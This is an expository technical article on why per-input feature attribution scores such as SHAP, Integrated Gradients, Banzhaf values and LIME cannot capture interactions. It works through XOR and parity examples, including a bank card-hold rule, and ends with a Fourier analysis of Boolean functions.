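# Limits of per-input importance scores for decision rules that combine many inputs

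## Feature attribution and rules that combine many inputs

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model, such as a loan refusal or the label on a photograph. These methods give each input (a word, a pixel, a column of a table) a number meant to express how much it mattered to that output. The numbers are easy to interpret for many models, but much harder to interpret when a decision depends on its inputs jointly, which can happen with as few as two inputs.

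Suppose a bank's software holds a card payment for review when exactly one of two statements is true: the customer is paying abroad, or the customer has filed a travel notice. This rule is called exclusive-or, or XOR. The bank expects payments abroad from customers who have filed a notice and payments at home from those who haven't. A payment abroad without a notice suggests theft, as does a payment at home on the card of someone who should be travelling. If a customer pays abroad without having filed a notice, the software holds the payment. Changing either input would have let the payment through, so the hold can't be attributed to one input alone. The effect of location also depends on the notice, since being abroad triggers the hold for customers without a notice and prevents it for customers with one.

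In statistics, two inputs interact when the influence of one depends on the other. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) uses the same definition. Interactions are common in language. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) gives the example of negation: a model that judges the sentiment of a sentence has to treat "not" and "good" together, and if it shows no interaction between the two words, it needs fixing.

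Many people use attribution scores, so it matters how they read them. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explaining a model. Feature attribution was the most common class of method, used by 70.6% of them, and respondents named 16 techniques within it. Almost a quarter had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were.

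### Masking, the reference and the value function

Most attribution methods compare the model's output with what it would have been without some of the inputs. Few models accept a missing input, so the analyst has to substitute a stand-in, called the reference here and the baseline in much of the literature. Masking means replacing some inputs with reference values and running the model again. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods that simulate removing inputs. Some insert a neutral value such as zero, others average over many possible values, and a few train a separate model for every subset of inputs.

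Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the example under explanation and $N$ the set of its $n$ inputs. The value function $v(T)$ is the model's output when the analyst keeps only the inputs in the set $T$ and masks the rest or averages them out. With everything kept, $v(N)$ is the ordinary output $f(x)$. With nothing kept, $v(\varnothing)$ is the output on the reference alone. For the held payment (abroad, no notice), writing 1 for "hold" and 0 for "pass", three choices of reference give three value functions:

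| Inputs kept | Reference: at home, no notice | Reference: abroad, notice filed | Average over all four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Location only | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Notice only | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The location alone is enough to produce the hold when the baseline is a customer at home without a notice, and the missing notice alone is enough when the baseline is a customer abroad with one. If the analyst averages over all combinations, neither input on its own changes the average output. The same happens with more inputs. For XOR on three inputs, *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) derives a value of exactly 1/2 whenever at least one of the three is averaged out.

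Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write the main options as a fixed reference $x'$, a reference drawn at random, and a conditional average:

$$v(T)=f(x_T;\,x'_{N\setminus T}),\qquad v(T)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,f(x_T;\,x'_{N\setminus T}),\qquad v(T)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X)\mid X_T=x_T\,].$$

Each option has a drawback. A fixed reference of all zeros is natural for an image, where it means a black picture, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that zero can be an arbitrary value in a table, where, for example, nobody has a height of zero. The conditional average comes closest to the idea of knowing only the inputs in $T$, but analysts usually have to estimate the distribution it needs, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes. The conditional average can also credit an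 input that the model never uses. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model squares $y$ and ignores $x$. In their data, $x=5$ occurs only with $y=5$, so the two inputs receive equal scores at that point.

### The scores

The simplest of the scores considered here is the gradient:

$$g_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The gradient of a network's output with respect to one input measures how fast the output changes when that input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of an image by the magnitude of this gradient. They reasoned that close to a given image, a complicated network behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the gradients.

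A gradient can be zero simply because the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore introduced Integrated Gradients, which follows the straight line from the reference to the example:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The score is the average slope along that line, multiplied by the change in the input. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually approximate the integral well enough. Both scores need a model with slopes. A rule defined only for on/off inputs has none, so its scores depend on how the model fills in the values between 0 and 1.

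The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among players. It needs only the value function:

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\big(v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big).$$

This is an input's average contribution to $v$ over all orders in which the inputs can be added one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the Shapley values of a model's expected output SHAP. They also gave ways to estimate these values, because the exact sum runs over exponentially many sets. Their definition uses the conditional average, but the most common software draws the masked inputs independently of the kept ones. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both currently used on language models, although *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that SHAP becomes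 computationally demanding on long texts.

The Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of voting power, drops the weights that depend on the size of the set:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big(v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big).$$

An input's Banzhaf value is the average change in the output when the input joins a set of other inputs, with every set counting equally. Most sets contain about half of the inputs, so those sets dominate the Banzhaf value, while a Shapley value gives each set size the same total weight. The difference may matter little in practice. Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) compared the two on models built from decision trees in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, and for three data sets the 20 most important inputs came out in the same order.

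The last method fits a simple model to the complicated one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as LIME. Their procedure masks random words of a text or patches of an image, records the model's output on each altered version $z$, and fits a linear surrogate to the results. With $z'_i=1$ for a kept input and $0$ for a masked one, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\Big(f(z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z'_i\Big)^2$$

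plus a penalty that keeps the number of non-zero weights small. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more influence to versions close to the original. Each weight $w_i$ says how much keeping input $i$ adds to the output in the best weighted sum. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model is highly non-linear even near the example, there may be no faithful explanation of this form.

LIME, SHAP and the Banzhaf value all amount to approximating the model by a weighted sum of single inputs. They differ in which masked inputs count most in the fit. Lundberg and Lee found the weighting of masked inputs under which a linear fit returns Shapley values exactly. In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) proved that a fit over all $2^n$ masks with equal weights returns the Banzhaf values. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows more generally that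 every score based on removing inputs is a linear combination of the numbers $v(T)$.

Several of these methods share a property called completeness, which also goes by the names efficiency and local accuracy. A method is complete when its scores add up to the output minus the reference output:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = v(N)-v(\varnothing).$$

The Shapley value satisfies completeness for any value function. Integrated Gradients satisfies it for a fixed reference, provided the model is smooth enough along the line from the reference to the input. Gradients, Banzhaf values and LIME weights need not add up to any particular total. Completeness is attractive because the scores account for the whole effect being explained. It also means that the effect of a combination of inputs must be assigned to the scores for single inputs, since there are no other entries. Sundararajan and Najmi describe attributions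 as "a kind of forced linearization of the function".

Completeness fixes the sum of the importance scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the example of a product of two inputs that both equal 1. If the reference sets both inputs to 0, they share the credit equally. If it sets only the second to 0, the second gets all the credit. The total is the same in both cases, and neither division is wrong, because each compares the example with a different reference.

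### Two meanings of "local"

The literature calls many of these methods local, a word with two easily confused meanings. Usually it means that the explanation concerns one example, such as why the model refused a particular applicant. Lundberg and Lee use it this way, and Covert and colleagues contrast local methods with global ones, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole data set. But a score can also be local in the sense that it belongs to one input, with no scores for pairs or larger groups of inputs.

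Whether an explanation covers one example or many is independent of whether it gives only one number per input. A permutation test shuffles one column of a data set and records how much the model's error grows, so it is global with respect to examples but still yields one number per input. The index that Dhamdhere and colleagues propose explains a single example and scores pairs of inputs as well as single ones. Averaging SHAP values over a million examples makes the explanation global, but it does not remedy the per-input limit because it adds no score for "location and notice together". The main concern here is the restriction to one number per input, which the term "per-input score" names unambiguously.

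### Rules that are sums and rules that are not

A few simple rules whose inputs are either on or off are enough to show what is lost under such a restriction.

- **Sum:** add up fixed amounts for the inputs that are on, like the bill for a basket of goods.
- **AND:** answer yes only if every input is on, like a vault that needs all its keys.
- **Majority:** answer yes if more than half of the inputs are on.
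- **Exact count:** answer yes if a given number of inputs is on, no more and no fewer. A ballot paper that is valid only with exactly one box ticked follows this rule.
- **Remainder of a count:** count the inputs that are on, divide by a fixed number and return what is left over.
- **Parity:** answer yes if the number of inputs that are on is odd. A hallway light with several switches works like this, since flipping any switch changes the light whatever the positions of the others. With two inputs, parity is XOR.

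Dhamdhere and colleagues use a quantity that separates the sum from the rest, the second difference

$$\delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T).$$

It compares the effect of adding input $j$ when $i$ is present with the effect of adding $j$ when $i$ is absent. If the two inputs do not interact, the result is zero. If it is zero for every pair and every set $T$ of other inputs, each input always contributes the same amount, and the rule is a sum of one-input effects. For three inputs, with "off" as the reference, the rules behave as follows:

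| Rule | Output with 0, 1, 2, 3 inputs on | Second difference of two inputs, third off | Second difference of two inputs, third on | Sum of one-input effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (1 for each input) | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Majority | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | No |
| Exact count (one on) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −2 | 1 | No |
| Remainder after dividing by 3 | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 0 | −3 | No |
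| Parity | 0, 1, 0, 1 | −2 | 2 | No |

Only the sum passes the additivity test. AND and the remainder both look additive when the third input is off, so a test against a single background can miss an interaction.

Importance scores fail less badly on some rules than on others. AND and majority both count the inputs that are on and compare the count with a threshold. Whether an explanation has to account for the threshold or only the sum depends on which output the analyst chooses to explain. Many classifiers first compute a raw score, the logit, and then convert it into a probability. A model with the logit $10(x_1+x_2)-15$ gives a probability of about 0.99 when both inputs are on and below 0.01 otherwise, so it effectively computes AND, even though the logit is linear in the inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses this choice for LIME and points out that the weights of a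 surrogate fitted to logits are further removed from the model's final decision.

No weighted sum with a threshold can reproduce parity. In the bank's rule, being abroad triggers the hold for customers without a notice and prevents it for customers with one, so its weight would have to be both positive and negative. Rules that require an exact number of inputs to be on have the same problem, unless that number is zero or all of them, because turning on one more input can change the answer from no to yes or from yes to no.

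### What a reader may conclude from a score

Attribution methods calculate correctly on all of these rules. A Shapley value on parity is by definition an average contribution, and a LIME weight is a coefficient of the best fit. The doubtful step is inferring from these numbers how the model behaves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a medical example. Ruishan Liu and colleagues computed Shapley values for the eligibility criteria of cancer-drug trials and took values close to zero to mean that the criteria "had no effect" on the measure of patient survival. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this inference is invalid in general, as is inferring from a positive score that raising the input would raise the output.

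Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, closed their paper by saying that they had not addressed the interactions between inputs or the logic the network employs. The claim to test is that this limitation is inherent to per-input scores, so estimating them more accurately would not remove it. If so, every score could be correct by its own definition, and a reader might still be unable to infer which rule the model follows, or even whether changing one input would change the output.

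## What attribution methods return on a parity function

Parity on three inputs is small enough to work out every score by hand. The arithmetic is easiest if each input is +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, because the rule is then a product:

$$f(x)=x_1x_2x_3.$$

Reversing the sign of any one input reverses the sign of the product, so the product is +1 for four of the eight possible input combinations and −1 for the other four.

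### Five scores by hand

Let the reference be the uniform distribution, so that a masked input is equally likely to be +1 or −1. As with the three-input XOR in the introduction, masking even one input leaves both outputs equally likely, so the value function is zero for every set except the full one:

$$v(T)=0\ \text{ for } T\neq N,\qquad v(N)=f(x).$$

The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. An input contributes only when it comes last, and it then contributes all of $f(x)$. Each of the three inputs comes last in a third of the orders, so each receives $f(x)/3$. The axioms behind the Shapley value give the same answer without averaging. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows this for games in which the players earn something only if all of them take part. Such players are interchangeable, so their scores must be equal,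 and the scores must add up to the total.

The Banzhaf value averages, with equal weight, the effect of adding an input to each of the four subsets of the other two. Adding the input changes the value function only when the subset contains both others, so each input's score is $f(x)/4$. The three scores add up to three quarters of the output.

For Integrated Gradients, let the product formula also define the output for values between −1 and +1. The all-zero point lies halfway between the two settings of every input, and the product there is 0. On the line from that point to $x$,

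$$\mathrm{IG}_1=x_1\int_0^1(\alpha x_2)(\alpha x_3)\,d\alpha=x_1x_2x_3\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\frac{f(x)}{3}.$$

The result agrees with SHAP's because averaging an input of this product over +1 and −1 has the same effect as setting it to zero.

The gradient for the first input is $x_2x_3$, the product of the other two. It is always +1 or −1.

The last score comes from a linear surrogate fitted to the outputs on all eight inputs with equal weight. The best coefficient for $x_1$ is the average of $x_1f(x)$, which equals the average of $x_2x_3$. This product is +1 on four inputs and −1 on the other four, so the coefficient is 0. The other coefficients and the constant are also 0, so the surrogate predicts 0 everywhere and has an R squared of 0. LIME would return these weights if masking an input meant reversing its sign and every mask counted equally. The equal-weight fit that returns Banzhaf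 values approximates the averaged outputs $v(T)$ rather than the outputs on individual inputs.

The same steps work for a parity of $n$ inputs, with $n$ at least 2:

| Score for input $i$ | Three inputs | $n$ inputs | Twenty inputs, all +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, uniform reference | $f(x)/3$ | $f(x)/n$ | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | $f(x)/3$ | $f(x)/n$ | 0.05 |
| Banzhaf, uniform reference | $f(x)/4$ | $f(x)/2^{\,n-1}$ | about 0.000002 |
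| Gradient | product of the other two | product of the others | 1 |
| Linear surrogate, uniform perturbations | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the rows describe the same rule, in which flipping any single input reverses the output. One general formula produces all these numbers, and the next section derives it using Fourier analysis.

SHAP's scores are a poor linear approximation of parity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the regression that returns Shapley values has to match the value function exactly when all inputs are masked and when all are kept. For parity at (1, 1, 1), the fitted sum is wrong at the other six masks. It predicts 1/3 when one input is kept and 2/3 when two are kept, but the true value is 0 in both cases.

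### A parity and an average with the same scores

Compare this parity with the average of the same inputs,

$$g(x)=\frac{x_1+x_2+x_3}{3}.$$

At (1, 1, 1) both functions return 1. Masking an input of the average removes exactly its third of the total, so each SHAP value is 1/3. The slope of the average is 1/3 everywhere, so each Integrated Gradients score is 1/3 as well. The average output over all inputs is 0 for both functions, as is the output at the all-zero point. Nothing in either explanation separates the two rules, but their behaviour differs as soon as an input changes:

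| At (1, 1, 1) | Parity | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP values | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Output after one flip | −1 | 1/3 |
| Output after two flips | 1 | −1/3 |
| Output after three flips | −1 | −1 |

Flipping one input from +1 to −1 lowers the average by 2/3, twice the input's score, as a reader who treats the scores as weights would expect. The same flip lowers the parity by 2, three times as much. A second flip lowers the average further but restores the parity to its original value.

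The other scores differ between these two functions. At (1, 1, 1), the Banzhaf values are 1/4 for the parity and 1/3 for the average, the gradients are 1 and 1/3, and the surrogate weights are 0 and 1/3. But each of these scores is identical for some other pair of functions. A function that always returns 1 has the same surrogate weights and output at this point as the parity, although flipping any one input changes only the parity's output. The function $x_1+x_2+x_3-2$ has the same output and gradient as the parity at (1, 1, 1), and the same output after any one flip, but after two flips it returns −3 while the parity returns 1.

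Someone who saw explanations for several different examples could also rule out the average. At (1, 1, −1), the parity gives every input a SHAP value of −1/3, while the average gives 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3. The explanations coincide only when all three inputs are equal. The reader of these explanations would still learn little about the parity, because its SHAP values are always the output divided by three. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalize this comparison by asking which functions share both the output and the explanation.

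### XOR with a zero baseline

So far the reference has treated +1 and −1 alike, but analysts often use a baseline of zeros, which for on/off inputs means that everything is off. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, applied Integrated Gradients with this baseline to a neural network representing XOR, whose output was high when exactly one input was on. The method gave the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) identical attributions.

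For an exact XOR with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of zero at (0, 0) and at (1, 1). At (0, 0) the example is the baseline itself, so there is no difference to explain. XOR can be written as $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$, so at the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope with respect to either input is $1-2\alpha$, which falls from 1 to −1 and averages zero. The Shapley value is also zero at (1, 1) because an input raises the output from 0 to 1 if it comes first and lowers it from 1 to 0 if it comes second, and the two changes average to zero. Janizek and colleagues propose a score for pairs of inputs that distinguishes the two cases, with a negative interaction at (1, 1) and none at (0, 0).

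In the bank's rule, (0, 0) is a customer at home without a travel notice and (1, 1) is a customer abroad who has filed one. The software passes both payments. The following table gives the SHAP values for location and notice, in that order, under the three references from the introduction, with 1 for "hold" and 0 for "pass":

| Customer | Output | Reference: at home, no notice | Reference: abroad, notice filed | Average over all four combinations |
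|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, no notice | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1/4, −1/4 |
| Abroad, notice filed | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1/4, −1/4 |
| Abroad, no notice | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| At home, notice filed | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

For each of the four customers, changing either input would change the decision, yet six of the eight scores under each fixed reference are zero. Averaging over all combinations avoids the zeros, but the scores then only repeat the decision, since each is −1/4 if the payment passes and 1/4 if it is on hold.

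With more inputs, the Shapley values depend on whether the number of inputs is odd or even. Suppose a hallway light has several switches, all on, and the baseline is all off. Flipping the switches on one at a time turns the light on, then off, then on again. With five switches, the light ends up on and each switch gets a Shapley value of 1/5. With four, the light ends up off and each switch gets 0, although flipping any one of them would still change the light.

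The gradient avoids these problems for the product formula, but may not for a network trained to compute it. The formula's gradient is never zero, and flipping input $i$ changes the output by exactly $-2x_i$ times the gradient for that input. A trained network, however, need not follow the formula between the inputs' on and off settings. Janizek and colleagues point out that their XOR network had levelled off at all four data points. Its gradient is then close to zero at those points, so a reader would see almost no sensitivity to either input, even though flipping either one changes the answer.

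### Importance over a whole data set

Global scores have the same problem. In *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020) drew 10,000 examples of two independent fair coin flips, labelled them by XOR and trained a classifier with XGBoost, a widely used program that builds models from many decision trees. The classifier was perfectly accurate. XGBoost's built-in importance score, called gain, credits each input with the improvement in accuracy on the branches that use it. One input scored about 1 and the other about 0, and either input could get the high score.

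The ranking comes from the order of the splits. Splitting on the location first does not improve the tree's predictions, because half the payments on each branch are still holds. Splitting on the notice next classifies every payment correctly, so the notice receives all the gain. Chance imbalances in the sample determine which input the tree splits on first, so the ranking gives no information about the rule.

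SHAP gave each input a score of 3.19 in the same experiment. Models trained on one input at a time did no better than a model without inputs, and every pairwise measure of dependence between an input and the label was zero. An analyst who screened the inputs one by one before training would have discarded both.

Another common method, leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, refits the model without one input and records the loss in predictive power. For XOR on fair, independent inputs, removing either input removes all of it. Four reasonable ways to measure importance therefore give four different answers, here as shares of the total:

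| Global score on XOR | Location | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive power of the input alone | 0 | 0 |
| Tree gain | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Shapley division of predictive power | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Loss when the input is left out (LOCO) | 1 | 1 |

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, developed a method called DIP that breaks such scores into parts. They measure the predictive power of a set of inputs by the variance in the target that the best possible predictor can explain from those inputs. The LOCO score of an input then splits as

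$$\text{LOCO}=\text{standalone}+\text{interaction}-\text{dependence}.$$

The standalone part is what the input explains by itself. The interaction part is the variance missed by the best model that adds a function of this input to a function of all the others. The dependence part reflects statistical relations between the inputs. It is usually positive, because related inputs share some information, but it can be negative.

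In one example, two binary inputs agree three quarters of the time. The target is 7 if at least one input is on and −1 otherwise, which equals $4x_1+4x_2+4\,\mathrm{XOR}(x_1,x_2)-1$. Each input alone explains a variance of 9 and the two together explain 15, so each has a LOCO score of 6. That score is the standalone 9, plus 3 from the XOR term, minus 6 for the dependence between the inputs. Without the XOR term, it would be 3. For plain XOR on independent inputs, the standalone and dependence parts are zero, so the whole LOCO score comes from the interaction.

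König and colleagues also applied DIP to house prices in about 20,000 Californian districts. Longitude and latitude had the highest LOCO scores, mostly because of interactions, since a location needs both coordinates. For wine quality, residual sugar scored highly although it predicted little by itself. The main reason was its dependence with density. Sugar makes wine denser, and sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, which cancel unless the model includes both. A high score for an input that predicts little by itself therefore does not establish an interaction.

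DIP is more informative than a single number, but it only reports how an input works with all the others together. For a three-input parity, it correctly attributes each input's whole score to interaction. Testing the inputs in pairs would then find nothing, because no two of them explain any variance without the third.

### Sufficient conditions and counterfactuals

Some explanations give a set of inputs instead of a list of scores. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines the two main kinds. A sufficient condition, or abductive explanation, is a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take. A contrastive explanation is a set of inputs that can be changed to alter the output while the others stay fixed. Both sets must be minimal, meaning they have no superfluous members.

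On parity, a sufficient condition has to fix every input, since any free input could reverse the result. Each input is a contrastive explanation by itself, and flipping any one input gives a nearest counterfactual, the closest set of input values with a different output. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that, in general, the sufficient conditions are exactly the minimal sets that share a member with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Since each parity input is a contrastive explanation by itself, only the full set of inputs shares a member with all of them.

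These explanations separate the parity from the average. To treat the average as a yes/no rule, let it answer yes when it is above zero, which makes it a majority vote. At (1, 1, 1) the three rules below compare as follows:

| Rule | Sufficient conditions | Nearest counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | All three inputs | Any one flip |
| Majority | Any two inputs | Any two flips |
| AND | All three inputs | Any one flip |

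Parity and AND are still indistinguishable at this point, but they differ at (1, 1, −1), where the third input alone guarantees AND's answer of no, while parity still depends on all three. Rule-type explanations also describe one example at a time, so they can be consistent with several rules. Their advantage is that they answer the question about flips directly.

Allowing some error does not shorten the sufficient condition for parity. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, count a set of inputs as sufficient if the output stays the same with high probability when the other inputs are random. For parity, leaving even one input random makes both outputs equally likely, so fixing 19 of 20 inputs predicts the output no better than fixing none.

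Finding the relevant inputs can be difficult even when there are few of them. Anchors, a method Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced after LIME, builds a sufficient condition by repeatedly adding the input that most improves its estimated precision. Blanc and colleagues consider a model that computes the XOR of two inputs among $d$. Those two inputs suffice, but neither improves the precision on its own, so the search cannot distinguish them from the others and may include all $d-2$ irrelevant inputs. Blanc and colleagues' algorithm instead adds the input that most reduces the output's sensitivity to random changes in the inputs. Only fixing one of the two XOR inputs reduces this sensitivity. The algorithm's guarantee holds for most combinations of input values, not all, and assumes that the inputs are binary and uniformly random.

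Long sufficient conditions and short counterfactuals also occur in trained models. Ignatiev and colleagues computed both for 3,755 predictions on 21 tabular data sets with 7 to 60 features. For tree ensembles, sufficient conditions averaged nine features, while changing about two features was enough to alter the prediction. For small neural networks, the averages were about 20 and two. A set of inputs whose change would alter a prediction is therefore often far too small to guarantee that prediction. This pattern doesn't show that the models compute parities, since AND also produces it when every input is on.

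### The reply from symmetry

One defence of SHAP is that the inputs to a parity function are interchangeable, so they should receive equal scores. Fryer and colleagues take this view of XOR. They call the unequal gain scores misleading because both inputs are equally important, and they count the equal SHAP values in SHAP's favour. This is correct as a comparison between the inputs, since ranking the location above the notice would imply a difference that the rule does not contain.

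Even on this defence, the scores contain no information beyond the symmetry of the inputs and the total. At (1, 1, 1), the three inputs are interchangeable and the scores sum to 1, so each score must be 1/3. This is true for parity, the average, and AND with "off" as the reference. A reader who already knew that the inputs were interchangeable could have written down the scores without running the model.

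Equal scores also do not imply that inputs play equal roles. Sivill and Flach (2023) give the example $f=x_1+2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) in *Shapley Sets*, with independent inputs that each average zero. All three inputs have a Shapley value of 1. But replacing $x_1$ by its average lowers the output from 3 to 2, while replacing $x_2$ or $x_3$ lowers it from 3 to 1. The product contributes 2, which the Shapley values split equally between $x_2$ and $x_3$, even though replacing either one removes the whole contribution. Sivill and Flach conclude that $x_2$ and $x_3$ should share a single score of 2.

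Equal scores for the inputs of a parity function can be defended as shares of credit, but not as effects of changing an input. The two readings agree when the rule is a sum. On a parity of $n$ inputs, each input's share is $1/n$, which shrinks as inputs are added, while flipping any one input still reverses the output.

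## Fourier analysis of what per-input scores keep and lose

For a three-input parity, the five methods gave one input scores of 1/3, 1/3, 1/4, 1 and 0 when all three inputs were on. All five scores come from one formula, and deriving it requires the Fourier analysis of Boolean functions, which expresses any function of on/off inputs as a weighted sum of parities. That sum makes it easy to see which parts of a model's output contribute to a per-input score and with what weight.

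### Writing a rule as a sum of parities

Let each input again be +1 for on and −1 for off. For a set $S$ of inputs, write $\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$ for the parity of that set, with $\chi_\varnothing=1$. Every function $f$ of $n$ such inputs has exactly one expansion

$$f(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x),\qquad \hat f(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x)\chi_S(x)],$$

where the average runs over all $2^n$ input combinations with equal weight. The number $\hat f(S)$ is the Fourier coefficient of $S$, and it measures how closely the output follows the parity of $S$. The formula for the coefficients works because the product of two different parities is itself the parity of some non-empty set, which averages to zero.

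Majority on three inputs, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, is a useful example:

$$\mathrm{maj}(x)=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3)-\tfrac12\,x_1x_2x_3.$$

So a simple vote contains a three-input parity, with a weight as large as that of any single voter.

Parseval's identity connects the coefficients to the size of the output: the average of $f(x)^2$ equals the sum of all the squared coefficients. The coefficient of the empty set is the average output, and leaving it out gives the variance:

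$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\sum_{S\neq\varnothing}\hat f(S)^2=W_1+W_2+\dots+W_n,\qquad W_k=\sum_{|S|=k}\hat f(S)^2.$$

$W_k$ is the weight at order $k$. For the majority of three inputs, $W_1=3/4$ and $W_3=1/4$, so three quarters of the variance comes from the separate effects of the inputs and one quarter from all three jointly.

Statisticians know this split as the analysis of variance, or ANOVA. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) shows that ANOVA matches the Fourier expansion when the inputs are independent and each is on half the time. Real data rarely meet these conditions. For instance, if a table codes a customer's region as several on/off columns, only one can be on at a time. Ferrere and colleagues therefore rescale each parity by the probability of the input values it involves, which extends the expansion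 to other distributions. But when inputs are correlated, the terms can be correlated with one another too, so the variance no longer splits into a separate share for each order. If some combinations of inputs never occur, many decompositions fit equally well, and there is no agreed way to choose among them. The calculations below assume independent inputs that are on half the time, unless another distribution is given.

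### One formula for five scores

Suppose the analyst averages masked inputs over +1 and −1. Any term that contains a masked input then averages to zero, and only the terms made up entirely of kept inputs remain:

$$v(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x).$$

The Shapley value adds the inputs in a random order. The term for $S$ appears in $v$ all at once, when the last member of $S$ arrives. Each member is equally likely to be last, so each receives an equal share of the term:

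$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x)}{|S|}.$$

The other scores differ only in the fraction of each term that they give to an input. For the Banzhaf value, input $i$ joins a random set of other inputs and completes $S$ only if the remaining $|S|-1$ members are already there, which has probability $1/2^{|S|-1}$. For Integrated Gradients from the all-zero point, the slope of the term grows as $\alpha^{|S|-1}$ along the line, and the integral of this power is $1/|S|$. The gradient takes the whole term. The linear surrogate takes only the terms of order one. After multiplying the gradient and the surrogate weight by $x_i$, so that all the scores are in the same units, each score has the form

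$$\text{score}_i(x)=\sum_{S\ni i}c_{|S|}\,\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x)$$

with the following fractions:

| Score | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | $c_{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, uniform reference | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| Banzhaf, uniform reference | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/512 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Surrogate weight times input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

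A parity of all the inputs has a single non-zero coefficient, so each input's score is the output times the fraction for that coefficient's order. For other rules, every method except the surrogate adds terms of different orders into one number, and a reader cannot recover the separate terms from it.

Flipping input $i$ reverses the sign of every term that contains it, so the output changes by

$$f(x)-f(x\text{ with }i\text{ flipped})=2\sum_{S\ni i}\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x).$$

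Flipping an input changes the output by twice the input's gradient score. The SHAP value is guaranteed to be half the effect of a flip only if the input takes part in no interactions. For majority at (1, 1, 1), each input has an order-one term of 1/2 and an order-three term of −1/2. These cancel, so no single flip changes the result. The SHAP value includes only a third of the order-three term, so it is $1/2-1/6=1/3$. At this point, majority therefore has the same output and SHAP values as the parity and the average of the three inputs, although a single flip changes the parity and the average.

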